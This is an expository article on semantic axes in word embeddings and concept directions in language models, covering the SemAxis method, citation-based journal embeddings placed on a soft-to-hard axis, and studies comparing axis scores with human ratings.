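# Semantic Axes in Word Embeddings and Concept Directions in Language Models

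## What are a semantic axis and a concept direction?

A semantic axis is a direction in a space of word vectors that runs from one end of a contrast, such as "soft", to the other, such as "hard". Researchers compute it by subtracting the vectors of words that stand for the first end from the vectors of words that stand for the second. They then use any other word's position along this direction as its place on the scale. Researchers developed the method around word embeddings, which are tables that give each word one fixed list of numbers, but it works on anything that has such a list. For example, researchers who study science have used it to place journals between soft and hard. Language models also compute lists of numbers, and researchers now commonly use the same subtraction to look inside them for a concept direction, which is a direction along which the model represents a concept such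 as sentiment or truthfulness.

### Vectors learned from contexts

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to a point. A word embedding typically uses a few hundred numbers per word, too many to draw, but lengths and angles follow the same formulas as in two dimensions.

The numbers in a word's vector come from training on a prediction task. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) described two versions of this task, best known by the name of the software, word2vec. In the "continuous bag-of-words" version, a program averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four words after it, and uses the average to guess the missing word. In the "skip-gram" version, the program starts from one word and guesses its neighbours, up to ten places to either side,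 with less weight on the distant ones. After each guess, the program adjusts the vectors slightly to make the right answer more probable. "Sofa" and "couch" end up with similar vectors, without anyone supplying definitions, because they appear near similar words and training therefore adjusts their vectors in similar ways.

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. To compute it, multiply the vectors coordinate by coordinate, add up the products (this sum is the dot product), and divide by the two lengths:

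$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, regardless of their lengths. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, most pairs of vectors are close to perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.3 can be substantial.

Few people were surprised that similar words have similar vectors. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) reported a more surprising result in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*: pairs of words with the same relation tend to differ by roughly the same offset. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector very close to "queen". A rough explanation is that subtraction cancels whatever two words share. "Woman" and "man" both occur near words for adults, jobs and families, so the difference between their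 vectors reflects the contexts in which they differ. If "queen" and "king" differ in much the same contexts, then "queen" minus "king" points in much the same direction as "woman" minus "man".

How well this works depends on the relation and the test. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues wrote 19,544 analogy questions and counted an answer as correct only if the nearest word was exactly the expected one. Their skip-gram vectors, with 640 numbers per word, got 55% of the semantic questions and 59% of the grammatical ones. The search excluded the words in the question, so "king" could never be the answer to the "king" question. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point to a larger discrepancy in the results for GloVe, another widely used embedding, which scored 75% on one analogy test and below 30% on a broader one. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar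 (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, judged the standard test flawed, partly because the difference between almost any country and almost any capital (France and London, say) may point in a similar direction, which is not the same as a regular step from each country to its own capital. They still found that several popular embeddings encode real regularities. Differences between word vectors therefore carry meaning for some relations but not all, and success on a famous example is poor evidence that the method will work on another.

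### The recipe, and what zero means

A single pair such as "woman" and "man" gives a noisy direction, since every word has meanings that have nothing to do with the contrast. The standard remedy is to average several words at each end. An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, set the recipe out in its simplest form. Choose pole words for the two ends, with vectors **p**₁ … **p**ₙ for one pole and **q**₁ … **q**ₘ for the other. Average each pole and subtract:

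$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{p}_i \;-\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{q}_j$$

Then score any word **w** by its cosine with the axis:

$$\text{score}(\mathbf{w}) = \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|\,\|\mathbf{a}\|}$$

Many researchers use antonym pairs instead of two separate lists. When both poles have the same number of words, averaging the pairs' differences gives the same axis as subtracting one pole's average from the other's. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, also scale each pair's difference to length 1 before averaging, so that a pair whose words lie far apart does not dominate the average.

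In a two-dimensional example with one word per pole, let "hard" be (3, 1) and "soft" be (1, 2). The axis is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1), and its length is √5, about 2.24. For an item at (2, 2), the dot product with the axis is 4 − 2 = 2 and the item's length is about 2.83, so the score is 2 / (2.83 × 2.24), or about 0.32. An item at (1, 3) has a dot product of 2 − 3 = −1 and scores about −0.14.

| Item | Vector | Cosine with the axis | Length along the axis | Cosine with "hard" minus cosine with "soft" |
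|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hard" | (3, 1) | 0.71 | 2.24 | 0.29 |
| midpoint of the poles | (2, 1.5) | 0.45 | 1.12 | 0.05 |
| first item | (2, 2) | 0.32 | 0.89 | −0.05 |
| "soft" | (1, 2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.29 |
| second item | (1, 3) | −0.14 | −0.45 | −0.39 |

The point halfway between the poles scores 0.45 and "soft" itself scores zero, so a score of zero does not mean "neither hard nor soft" here. The item at (2, 2) has a positive score even though it is nearer to "soft" than to "hard". This happens because a cosine measures angles at the origin, and nothing in the recipe puts the origin between the two poles.

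Real embeddings behave the same way. The course module *SemAxis: Meaning as Direction* subtracts the vector for "bad" from the vector for "good" in a set of GloVe embeddings and scores five words on the resulting axis. "Excellent" scores 0.523 and "terrible" −0.208, but "stone" scores 0.181, "flower" 0.204 and "mediocre" −0.001. Zero on this axis falls on a mildly unfavourable word, and a neutral word like "stone" scores as positive. Comparisons between words can still be valid, but the sign of a score can't be interpreted until someone works out where the middle of the scale lies.

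The last two columns of the table are alternative scoring rules. The length along the axis is the dot product divided by the axis's length only, so an item with a long vector can score high without pointing closely along the axis. People call both this and the cosine a "projection", though the cosine is the more common choice. The final column scores the item against each pole separately and subtracts one score from the other. In the toy example, all three rules give the same order and differ only in where zero falls. However, an item at (1, 0) would score higher than "hard" by cosine (0.89 against 0.71) and lower by length (0.89 against 2.24). Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, compared the rules in the last two columns and a third rule, based on a word's nearest neighbours, on gender axes in real embeddings. Agreement between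 the rules was rather low for most words and most pole pairs, so a description of a word's position on an axis is incomplete without the rule used.

### The semantic differential

Psychologists used scales of this kind long before word embeddings. In the 1950s Charles Osgood developed the semantic differential, a questionnaire in which people mark a word's place between two opposite adjectives, such as soft and hard, warm and cold, or ugly and beautiful. A word's rating on each scale is the average of the respondents' marks. Here the middle position does mean "neutral", because the questionnaire presents it that way.

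Osgood then asked which scales rise and fall together. If people who call a thing soft also tend to call it kind, the two scales overlap, and a statistical method called factor analysis can replace them with fewer underlying dimensions. It reduced dozens of scales largely to three: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Evaluation accounted for the largest share of the differences between ratings. According to Kozlowski and colleagues, the same three dimensions appeared across a wide variety of countries and cultural groups. Other dimensions also appear, and in some domains the three are correlated. For example, political concepts rated as good also tended to be rated as strong and active.

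The semantic differential provides human ratings that researchers can use to check an axis. People's ratings on soft–hard and kind–cruel are correlated, so a soft–hard axis that partly lines up with a kind–cruel axis may accurately reflect how people use the words. An axis completely independent of all others would, in this respect, be less faithful to human judgement.

### Inside a language model

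Most current language models are transformers. The model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token embedding table holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary; *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes these vectors as the rows of a matrix. This table is an ordinary word embedding, learned as part of the larger model, and the recipe above applies to it unchanged.

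The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it, as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes in one line:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

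Here *h* with index ℓ is the vector for one token after layer ℓ. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer for a given token is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a probability for every possible next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and from which later layers read what earlier layers wrote.

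An activation differs from a word embedding mainly in that it depends on context. "Hard" has the same row in the embedding table whether the text is about a mattress or an exam, but its activations a few layers later can differ between the two. To find an axis in activation space, a researcher must therefore choose texts and a layer as well as words. Often the poles are two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without it, instead of words.

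The usual reason to expect a direction to correspond to a concept is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a neural network represents a concept as a direction in activation space, and that how far an activation extends along the direction reflects how strongly the concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn, for which the activation might extend far along directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the hypothesis its most widely used statement in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where they wrote the activation as a sum of each concept's strength multiplied by its direction. They gave a practical reason to expect this, which is that networks consist mostly of linear operations, and a later layer can pick out a concept in a single step if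 the concept lies along a direction. One of their examples of such a direction is the "woman" minus "man" difference.

The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis holds that all the concepts a network uses are directions, and the weak version holds that some are. Known exceptions count against the strong version. For example, models can represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because its defenders can accept any counterexample as one of the concepts that are not directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the hypothesis "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations they treat as the same. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of these papers assume the hypothesis to justify a method without testing it for the concept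 they study.

### Reliability, validity and three separate claims

Subtracting one average of word vectors from another always produces an axis, even when the words are unrelated. For example, subtracting the average vector for "ladder" and "mauve" from the average for "cheese" and "Tuesday" gives an axis on which every word has a score. We need other evidence that the scores mean anything, and psychologists who design tests divide the question of whether they do into two parts.

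Reliability is getting the same result when something irrelevant changes, such as the choice among equally good pole words or the random numbers used to start training an embedding. Validity is measuring the concept the axis is named after. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) urges researchers to keep the two apart because the remedies differ. An unreliable measure of the intended concept needs better items, but if a measure is reliable and tracks some other concept, it might still be useful under another name. The paper also warns against pursuing consistency alone, since a test made of copies of one question would be perfectly consistent. Similarly, an axis with "hard", "harder" and "hardest" at one pole and "soft", "softer" and "softest" at the other would probably give very stable scores, but we still wouldn't know whether it measures firmness, difficulty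 or severity.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Proxy Presumption* that much research calls a cosine "novelty" or "bias" without checking whether it is a valid measure of that concept. Part of their objection is mathematical. Suppose a vector has one part **c** that reflects the concept and another part **z** that reflects everything else, such as topic and style. The dot product of two such vectors is **c**·**c**′ + **z**·**z**′, and if the second term is larger, the score mostly measures things other than the concept. An axis has the same problem when the words chosen for its two poles also differ in other ways. If the "hard" words come mainly from engineering texts and the "soft" words from texts about infants, the axis also runs from infants to engineering. "Bolt" will then score as hard, but the score could reflect either its hardness or its association with engineering.

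For concept directions there is a further question, because a language model does something with its activations. People who report that a direction "represents" a concept may have any of three claims in mind:

- The axis ranks items as people do. The evidence is a correlation between scores on the axis and human ratings of the same items.
- The axis separates examples of the concept from other examples. The evidence is how well the scores sort new cases, ones that played no part in building the axis.
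- The model uses the direction. The evidence is an intervention: change the activations along the direction, for instance by adding a multiple of it (steering), and see whether the output changes as the concept would predict.

None of these guarantees the next. An axis may separate plainly true sentences from plainly false ones and still order doubtful sentences in a way no person would. Good sorting also does not show that the model uses the direction. Lee and colleagues describe this last gap as one between forming a representation and using it, and observe that the literature often conflates the two.

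In the toy example, suppose a later layer takes in a two-number activation (*x*, *y*) and responds only to *x* + 2*y*. Moving an item along the axis by (2, −1) changes that sum by 2 − 2 = 0, so steering along the axis has no effect on that layer, even though the axis still sorts hard items from soft ones.

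## How do journal-embedding studies find a soft-to-hard axis?

To place journals on a soft-to-hard axis, researchers need one vector per journal, which they usually derive from citations. No model then computes with these vectors, so a journal study can be right or wrong only about how its axis orders the journals.

In *Neural embeddings of scholarly periodicals reveal complex disciplinary organizations* (2021), Peng, Ke and colleagues trained word2vec on sequences of journals instead of sentences. The study set the pattern for later work.

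### From citations to journal vectors

Peng and colleagues started from the Microsoft Academic Graph, an open database of papers and the citations between them. They kept only papers from journals and conference proceedings, which left 53 million papers from 1800 to 2016 and 402 million citations.

The sequences come from random walks through citations. A program picks a paper at random, moves to one of its references, then to one of that paper's references, and continues until it reaches a paper with no recorded references. Peng and colleagues compare this to a reader who cannot follow a paper in an unfamiliar field, looks up one of its references, and then has to look up one of that paper's references too. The program then replaces each paper with the journal that published it, so a trail of four papers might become *Social Forces*, *American Sociological Review*, *American Journal of Sociology*,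 *American Sociological Review*. Peng and colleagues collected 100 million trails and discarded any that stopped at the first paper.

Walking from paper to paper keeps more information than walking directly from journal to journal. A walk between journals could enter *Nature* from a physics journal and leave for a cell biology journal, because *Nature* cites both, whereas a walk that reaches a physics paper in *Nature* will usually continue to other physics papers.

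Word2vec then treats each journal as a word and each trail as a sentence. Peng and colleagues used the skip-gram version with a shortcut called negative sampling, in which the program learns to tell a journal's real neighbours from random ones. Every journal has two vectors during training, an input vector **v** and an output vector **u**. For a journal *I*, a journal *O* within ten places of it in a trail, and five journals *N*₁ … *N*₅ drawn at random, training tries to increase

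$$\log\sigma(\mathbf{u}_O\cdot\mathbf{v}_I)+\sum_{i=1}^{5}\log\sigma(-\mathbf{u}_{N_i}\cdot\mathbf{v}_I),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The first term grows when *I*'s input vector lines up with the output vector of its real neighbour, and the other terms grow when it points away from the output vectors of the random journals. Two journals that appear near the same journals in the trails therefore end up with similar input vectors, even if neither cites the other. Peng and colleagues kept the input vectors, each with 100 numbers and a length of 1. They dropped journals that occurred fewer than 50 times, which left 20,835 journals and proceedings.

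The vectors reflect subject matter. The nearest neighbours of *American Sociological Review* are *Social Forces* and *American Journal of Sociology*. Cosine similarity averages 0.54 for two journals in the same subdiscipline, 0.25 for two in the same discipline and 0.03 for two in different disciplines. Selection explains some of this gap, because the authors tried twelve combinations of settings and kept the one that best separated journals in the same field from random pairs.

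Paper abstracts also provide evidence from outside the citation data. Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Periodical embeddings uncover hidden interdisciplinary patterns in the subject classification scheme*, grouped journals by vectors of this kind and trained a simple classifier to guess a paper's group from the words of its abstract. They used more than 23 million abstracts. On average, the classifier correctly identified 51% of each group's papers, compared with 34% when the groups were the subject areas of Scopus, a commercial publication database. Groups made from plain counts of which journals get cited together reached 48%, close to the embedding's result.

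### The axis and the order of disciplines

Peng and colleagues defined the poles using the UCSD map of science, an existing catalogue that sorts journals into 13 disciplines. By matching names, they found discipline labels for 12,751 of their journals, excluding 29 multidisciplinary ones. The hard pole is the centroid, or average vector, of all the journals in "Math & Physics", and the soft pole is the centroid of all those in "Social Sciences" and "Humanities". They then followed the SemAxis method, including its cosine scores, using journals in place of words. Yong-Yeol Ahn is an author of both papers.

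"Hard" refers to the hierarchy of the sciences, an idea that goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Auguste Comte. The hierarchy runs from mathematics and physics at the bottom to sociology at the top. Fields near the top study more complex subject matter, and supposedly have less codified knowledge and more competing theories.

Peng and colleagues report that hardness increases from sociology through psychology, biology, chemistry and physics to mathematics. This agrees with the usual hierarchy, for which they cite three references, including an xkcd comic. Their examples include the soft journals *Law & Society Review* and *Anthropological Quarterly* and the hard journals *Physics Reports*, *Fractals* and *Biophysical Journal*.

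Part of this order follows from arithmetic. Call the hard centroid **c**₊, the soft centroid **c**₋ and the axis **a** = **c**₊ − **c**₋. Every journal vector has length 1, so a journal's score is its dot product with **a** divided by the length of **a**. The average score of the hard-pole journals minus the average score of the soft-pole journals is then

$$\frac{\mathbf{c}_+\cdot\mathbf{a}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|}-\frac{\mathbf{c}_-\cdot\mathbf{a}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|}=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{a}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|}=\|\mathbf{a}\|$$

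The hard-pole journals must score higher on average than the soft-pole journals, because the gap between the two averages is a length and cannot be negative. The same would be true if the two poles were randomly chosen groups of journals, though the gap would be much smaller.

So the data could not have put mathematics and physics, taken together, below the social sciences and humanities. The soft pole includes sociology and at least part of psychology, since the catalogue lists social psychology under the social sciences. The step from physics to mathematics is also weak evidence, because both fields are in the hard pole and, according to Peng and colleagues' *Supplementary Materials* (2021), their subfields do not separate clearly along the axis. Of the six disciplines in the reported order, only biology and chemistry are outside both poles. Their positions between the poles, with chemistry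 nearer to physics, are a real result, but a much smaller one than a match of six disciplines suggests.

*Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* (Fanelli and Glänzel, 2013) independently supports biology's place in the middle. Fanelli and Glänzel sampled nearly 30,000 papers from 12 disciplines and measured features that earlier studies had linked to how much scholars in a field agree. The biological sciences fell between the physical and the social sciences in all but a few tests. Peng and colleagues cite this work, but they did not check whether journals with harder scores also show more agreement on such measures.

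The axis may measure closeness to mathematics and physics in the citation network rather than hardness. Either would explain why magnetic resonance imaging and neurology score as harder than psychiatry, headache and consciousness within brain research, and why signal processing and control systems score as harder than machine learning and data mining within computer science and electrical engineering. Imaging researchers build on physics whether or not their findings are more settled than those of headache researchers. The placement of *Biophysical Journal* also fits the closeness interpretation well. The two interpretations agree for most journals, so telling them apart would take cases where they differ, such as a mathematical field with many competing theories.

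### The social-to-life axis

Peng and colleagues built another axis from the same vectors. The social pole is again the centroid of the social science and humanities journals, and the opposite pole is the centroid of biology, biotechnology, infectious diseases, health professions and medical specialties. The 13 disciplines fall in a very different order on this axis. Chemistry, earth sciences, and mathematics and physics are mostly in the middle. Computer science, which was far from the social sciences on the soft-to-hard axis, is now the discipline closest to them.

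This is consistent because each axis compares a journal with only two poles. A journal's score is proportional to its dot product with the life centroid minus its dot product with the social centroid. A computer science journal can land near the social end without being much like a sociology journal, as long as it is even less like a medical one. Physics journals seem to be about equally unlike both. An item's position on an axis shows which pole it resembles more, but people can easily misread it as showing a strong resemblance to that pole.

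Choosing different poles changes the order, which also shows that the soft-to-hard axis isn't just the one dominant pattern in the data. However, far more of the order on the social-to-life axis follows from how the axis was constructed, because about 66% of the scored journals belong to one of its poles, compared with about 32% for the soft-to-hard axis, based on the journal counts in the supplement.

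### What the robustness checks establish

Peng and colleagues tested both axes by rebuilding them from other journals and comparing the new order of all 20,835 journals and proceedings with the original. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Journals used for the new poles | Soft-to-hard axis | Social-to-life axis |
|---|---|---|
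| Random sample of under 1% of the original pole journals | above 0.9 | above 0.9 |
| One pair of social science subfields | 0.73 (sociology and finance) | 0.82 (sociology and biostatistics) |
| Average over nine pairs of social science subfields | 0.73 (95% interval 0.69 to 0.77) | 0.71 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.78) |

The samples in the first row are journals drawn at random from the pole disciplines, with the draw repeated 100 times. "Math & Physics" has 738 journals in the catalogue, so a 1% sample contains about seven. That is enough to reproduce the order, because averaging cancels the peculiarities of single journals. This result is good evidence of reliability but not of validity, because whatever else the journals of a discipline share, such as topics and citation habits, is also present in every random sample.

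The other two rows use axes built entirely within the social sciences. The axis between two broad fields is also used to score the journals inside those fields, but the researchers note that the difference between soft and hard social science might not run in the same direction as the difference between social science and physics. They therefore built a new axis from sociology (soft) to finance (hard) and used it to order every journal in every discipline. They then repeated this with each combination of three soft subfields (law, social psychology, and leadership and organisational behaviour) and three hard ones (finance, statistics and operations research).

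This test is much more demanding than the random samples because the new poles contain no journals from "Math & Physics". An average correlation of 0.73 is impressive for such a narrow starting point, but one order still accounts for only a little over half of the variation in the other. The correlation also covers all disciplines at once, so much of the agreement could come from the broad separation between fields, and the order of journals within a field could be less stable.

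The choice of hard subfields is another reason the test only partly resolves Peng and colleagues' worry. They chose finance because of its close connections to mathematics and physics, and statistics and operations research are also mathematical. A direction from law to statistics should resemble one from the humanities to physics if both track the use of mathematics, whether or not using mathematics is the same as being hard. Peng and colleagues also ran no such test inside "Math & Physics", because they were unsure which of its subfields should count as softer.

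None of these checks compares the scores with independent ratings of hardness. The study surveyed 119 academics, but they ranked journals by similarity of topic, and only three chose mathematics and physics as their field. The academics also disagreed a great deal, with an average rank correlation of 0.14 between two people's rankings for the same journal. None of the three kinds of journal vector compared in the survey was clearly best.

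The paper's best outside evidence comes from a test of directions between single journals. As in the "king" and "queen" analogy, one can take a conference on language processing, subtract *American Sociological Review* and add *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The nearest result is ICML, a machine learning conference. If the direction is meaningful, ICML should share relatively more authors with the machine learning journal, and relatively fewer with the sociology journal, than the starting conference does. Peng and colleagues ran this test on all 78 pairs of disciplines. For social science paired with computer science and electrical engineering, an average of 84% of the steps passed, against 76% for vectors made from raw citation counts. The embedding did better than those vectors for every pair of disciplines. Shared authorship is a separate measure from citations, so the result shows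 that the directions capture something about how fields relate. But the test measures whether a step from one field towards another lands closer to it, which is a matter of topic.

### Later designs

Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Mapping the changing structure of science through diachronic periodical embeddings*, kept the citation trails but changed the scoring. They trained a separate embedding for each decade from the 1950s to the 2010s and computed centroids for physical science, life science and health science in each one. They then calculated a journal's cosine similarity to each centroid and rescaled the three values to add up to one, which gave the journal's position in a triangle. Because this method doesn't subtract one centroid from another, it doesn't produce an axis in the strict sense.

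With three poles, a journal can move away from physical science without moving towards medicine. Over the decades, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* all shifted from health science towards life science. The design also avoids the need to align spaces from different decades, because it uses cosines between a journal's vector and centroids from the same decade. Separate training runs produce spaces with different coordinates, so subtracting a journal's 1950s vector from its 2010s vector would be meaningless without first rotating one space to match the other.

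However, the rescaling hides how similar a journal is to the poles overall. Suppose a journal's cosines with the three centroids are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Divided by their total, they become 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. A journal with cosines of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 gets exactly the same place, although it barely resembles any of the poles. Subtracting the second cosine from the first would distinguish the two journals, giving 0.2 for one and 0.02 for the other. The problem matters most for social science journals, which have no pole of their own. Lyu and Ke place them in the same triangle, where they tend to be closer to physical and health science than to life science. These positions show only relative similarity, so the journals could still be far from all three poles.

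Lyu and Ke note that journals lie nearer to their own area's corner "by construction", as in the earlier study. The labels are also partly circular, because the vectors help determine the labels that define the poles. When Scopus lists a journal under several subject areas, Lyu and Ke choose the one most common among its 50 nearest journals in the embedding. The poles also change over time, as the number of journals with a Scopus label grows from 1,280 in the 1950s embedding to about 20,000 in the 2010s embedding. A journal's path through the triangle therefore combines its own movement with that of the centroids.

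Their main check compares a multidisciplinary journal's similarity to a field with the number of papers it publishes in that field. The logarithm of the number of papers explains 53% of the variation in similarity for *Nature*, and about 42% for *Science* and *PNAS*. But they assigned each paper to a field by its references, so both sides of the comparison come from citations. Errors in the database can also affect single journals. Lyu and Ke found that the database had mixed up *Social Work* with *Semantic Web*, which has the same initials, from the 2010s on. This could pull a social science journal towards computer science.

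Building the same axis from a different kind of data would be a stricter test of its reliability. *Understanding scholar-trajectories across scientific periodicals* (Fan, Blok and Lehmann, 2024) has suitable journal vectors, which were made to study careers and learned from the order in which about 29,000 researchers published in different journals. In these vectors, as in the citation embedding, the two nearest neighbours of *PNAS* are *Nature* and *Science*.

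*A semantic atlas of journals*, a paper in the *Journal of the Association for Information Science and Technology*, uses text instead. It runs more than 30 million abstracts from the life and social sciences through transformer models adapted to those fields, producing one vector per paper, and averages each journal's vectors into a centroid. Distances on the resulting two-dimensional maps correlate strongly with outside measures of shared topics and authors. The paper also reports semantic axes, including gradients along biologically meaningful dimensions and a "latent quality axis" that recovers prestige hierarchies. Since the vectors contain no citation data, this agreement with prestige is more informative than it would be in a citation embedding. But "quality" is a stronger label than the evidence supports, because prestigious journals may differ from others in topic, method and writing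 style as well as in quality.

The atlas seems to be the closest any published journal study has come to using a language model's activations. It takes a transformer's output vectors for abstracts and averages them into one fixed vector per journal, much as a word embedding has one per word. A study of activations would instead build the axis from a model's activations on abstracts from hard and soft journals, check whether it orders journals the same way citations do, and test by steering whether the model uses the direction.

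## How well do word-embedding axes match human ratings?

For ordinary words, researchers can easily check an axis against human ratings by asking people to rate the same words on the same scale. The journal studies did not do this, but four studies published between 2018 and 2022 did. Their axes matched human ratings closely on a few scales, such as good–bad and masculine–feminine, moderately on many others, and not at all on some.

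The studies mainly use two statistics, correlation and pair order. The correlation is 1 when axis scores rise in a straight line with the ratings and 0 when the two are unrelated. Its square is the share of the variation in ratings that the scores account for, so at a correlation of 0.5 the scores account for a quarter of the variation. Pair order is the percentage of all item pairs that the axis and the raters put in the same order, and guessing would get about 50%.

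### Sentiment

An and colleagues set out the standard method in a 2018 paper and used it to build 732 axes. They took pairs of opposites from ConceptNet, a public database of relations between concepts, removed near-duplicates, and kept the pairs that most crowdworkers accepted as opposites. The axes point in very different directions, with an average absolute cosine of about 0.06 between two axes. However, they checked the method against human judgements only for sentiment, using ten pole words at each end, including "lovely" and "horrible".

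Given one positive and one negative word from a standard English test set, the sentiment axis scored the positive word higher 92% of the time. Ordering words by how pleasant people find them was harder, with a rank correlation of 0.48, which corresponds to about 74% of pairs in the right order. On words from Twitter, the two results were 90% and 0.57. The axis slightly outperformed three more elaborate methods on both sets of words.

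An and colleagues argue that this result carries over to their other axes because they built those the same way. That is doubtful, because sentiment is close to evaluation, the strongest of Osgood's three dimensions, and so is probably one of the easiest scales to recover.

### Class, gender and race

Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, tested three scales that matter to sociologists. They asked 398 people in the United States to rate 59 items from 0 to 100 on class, gender and race. One question, for example, asked how working class or upper class a steak is. The other items were occupations, foods, clothes, vehicles, music genres, sports and first names. The researchers then built each axis from several antonym pairs and compared it with the average ratings in three embeddings:

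| Text behind the embedding | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, 2000–2012 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| News articles | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Web pages | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The gender axis matched human ratings well in every embedding and the class axis matched them moderately well, while the match for race depended heavily on the embedding. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest several reasons why the race axis matched poorly in the embedding trained on books. The collection includes many technical works with little discussion of race, converting the text to lower case left them with five antonym pairs instead of seven, and "black" and "white" are also colours. The technical works cannot be the whole explanation, since the match was not much better in the embedding trained on web pages.

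Kozlowski and colleagues also tested the method against ratings that psychologists published in 1958, in which 30 college students rated 360 words on 20 scales such as hard–soft. They compared the ratings of 349 of these words with an embedding trained on books from the 1950s. The correlation was positive on all 20 scales and above 0.60 on six, including kind–cruel, good–bad, beautiful–ugly and true–false. It tended to be low where the students had rated most words near the middle, as on rounded–angular. In 2025, Kozlowski and colleagues made a similar comparison inside language models.

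### Beliefs about people

Joseph and Morgan (2020), in *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, asked whether such differences come from the concept or from the method. They surveyed 247 respondents about 57 kinds of people, such as judges, toddlers and thugs, on 17 dimensions: goodness, strength, activity, age, gender, five racial or ethnic groups, and associations with seven institutions such as medicine and the family. They added data from three earlier surveys and tried many combinations of 12 embeddings with different sets of pole words and scoring rules.

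The average correlation over all combinations was 0.32. A careful researcher would do better by avoiding the worst combinations, but the best embedding depended on the dimension. Nine of the twelve embeddings gave the highest correlation for at least one dimension.

Joseph and Morgan found that the match between axes and human ratings depended more on which association they measured than on their method. The axes matched ratings of association with institutions best. Among age, gender and race, only gender matched well. The scoring rule had little effect on the correlations, and neither did the choice of pole words, except for gender, where replacing "he" and "she" with the words from the survey question lowered the correlation by about 0.5.

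They also checked individual beliefs, such as the age people expect a boy to be. Among comparisons where the survey averages clearly differed, the axes got about 75% right using the best method for each dimension. Accuracy was almost perfect for beliefs at the extremes of a scale and erratic near the middle. For instance, the axis for "Black" placed "thug" and "criminal" exactly as respondents did, but misplaced "liberal".

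### Spread in the ratings

Joseph and Morgan found that a dimension's accuracy correlated at 0.91 with how widely its average ratings varied. Simple arithmetic predicts such a pattern. Suppose an axis score equals the human rating plus a random error, and that the error is equally large on every scale. If the ratings have variance *V* and the errors have variance *E*, then

$$r=\sqrt{\frac{V}{V+E}}$$

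With *E* = 1, the correlation is 0.89 on a scale where the ratings have a variance of 4, and 0.45 on a scale where their variance is 0.25. The axis is equally precise in both cases, but the items on the second scale are too close together for it to separate them reliably.

A correlation therefore depends on the set of items as well as the axis. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans picked their 59 items to differ widely on the three scales, which raises the correlations. Joseph and Morgan warn that a list of identities with strong racial associations and weak gender associations might well have reversed their result. They also report results for an embedding that Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had altered to remove gender bias. Its gender axis had a correlation of 0.05 with beliefs about the occupations on Bolukbasi's list, which suggests that the alteration had worked, but the correlation was 0.4 for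 Joseph and Morgan's own list of identities.

### Properties of objects

*Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (Grand, Blank and colleagues, 2022) is the largest test of everyday scales. It reports 52 experiments, each pairing a category with a scale, such as animals with size or cities with danger. Most categories had 50 items, and 25 people rated the items in each experiment. Three words defined each pole of a scale, such as "large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny". Each scale used the same axis for every category.

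In GloVe embeddings, the median correlation with human ratings was 0.47, and the axes ordered a median of 65% of pairs the same way as the ratings. The middle half of the correlations ran from 0.21 to 0.65, and 32 of the 52 experiments were statistically significant on both measures. Disagreement among raters explains little of why the correlations fall short of 1, because the average ratings from two halves of the raters typically correlated at 0.94. The median correlation was 0.41 in FastText, another word embedding, and 0.33 in word2vec.

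Subtracting one pole from the other was essential. When Grand and colleagues scored items against only one pole, the median correlation dropped to 0.06, presumably because subtraction removes what the two poles share.

The same axis could work for one category and fail for another:

| Scale | Categories tested | Highest correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 6 | 0.94 (first names) | 0.70 (animals) |
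| Danger | 6 | 0.79 (weather) | 0.38 (sports) |
| Size | 4 | 0.70 (mythological creatures) | 0.14 (cities) |
| Intelligence | 6 | 0.65 (first names) | 0.08 (animals) |
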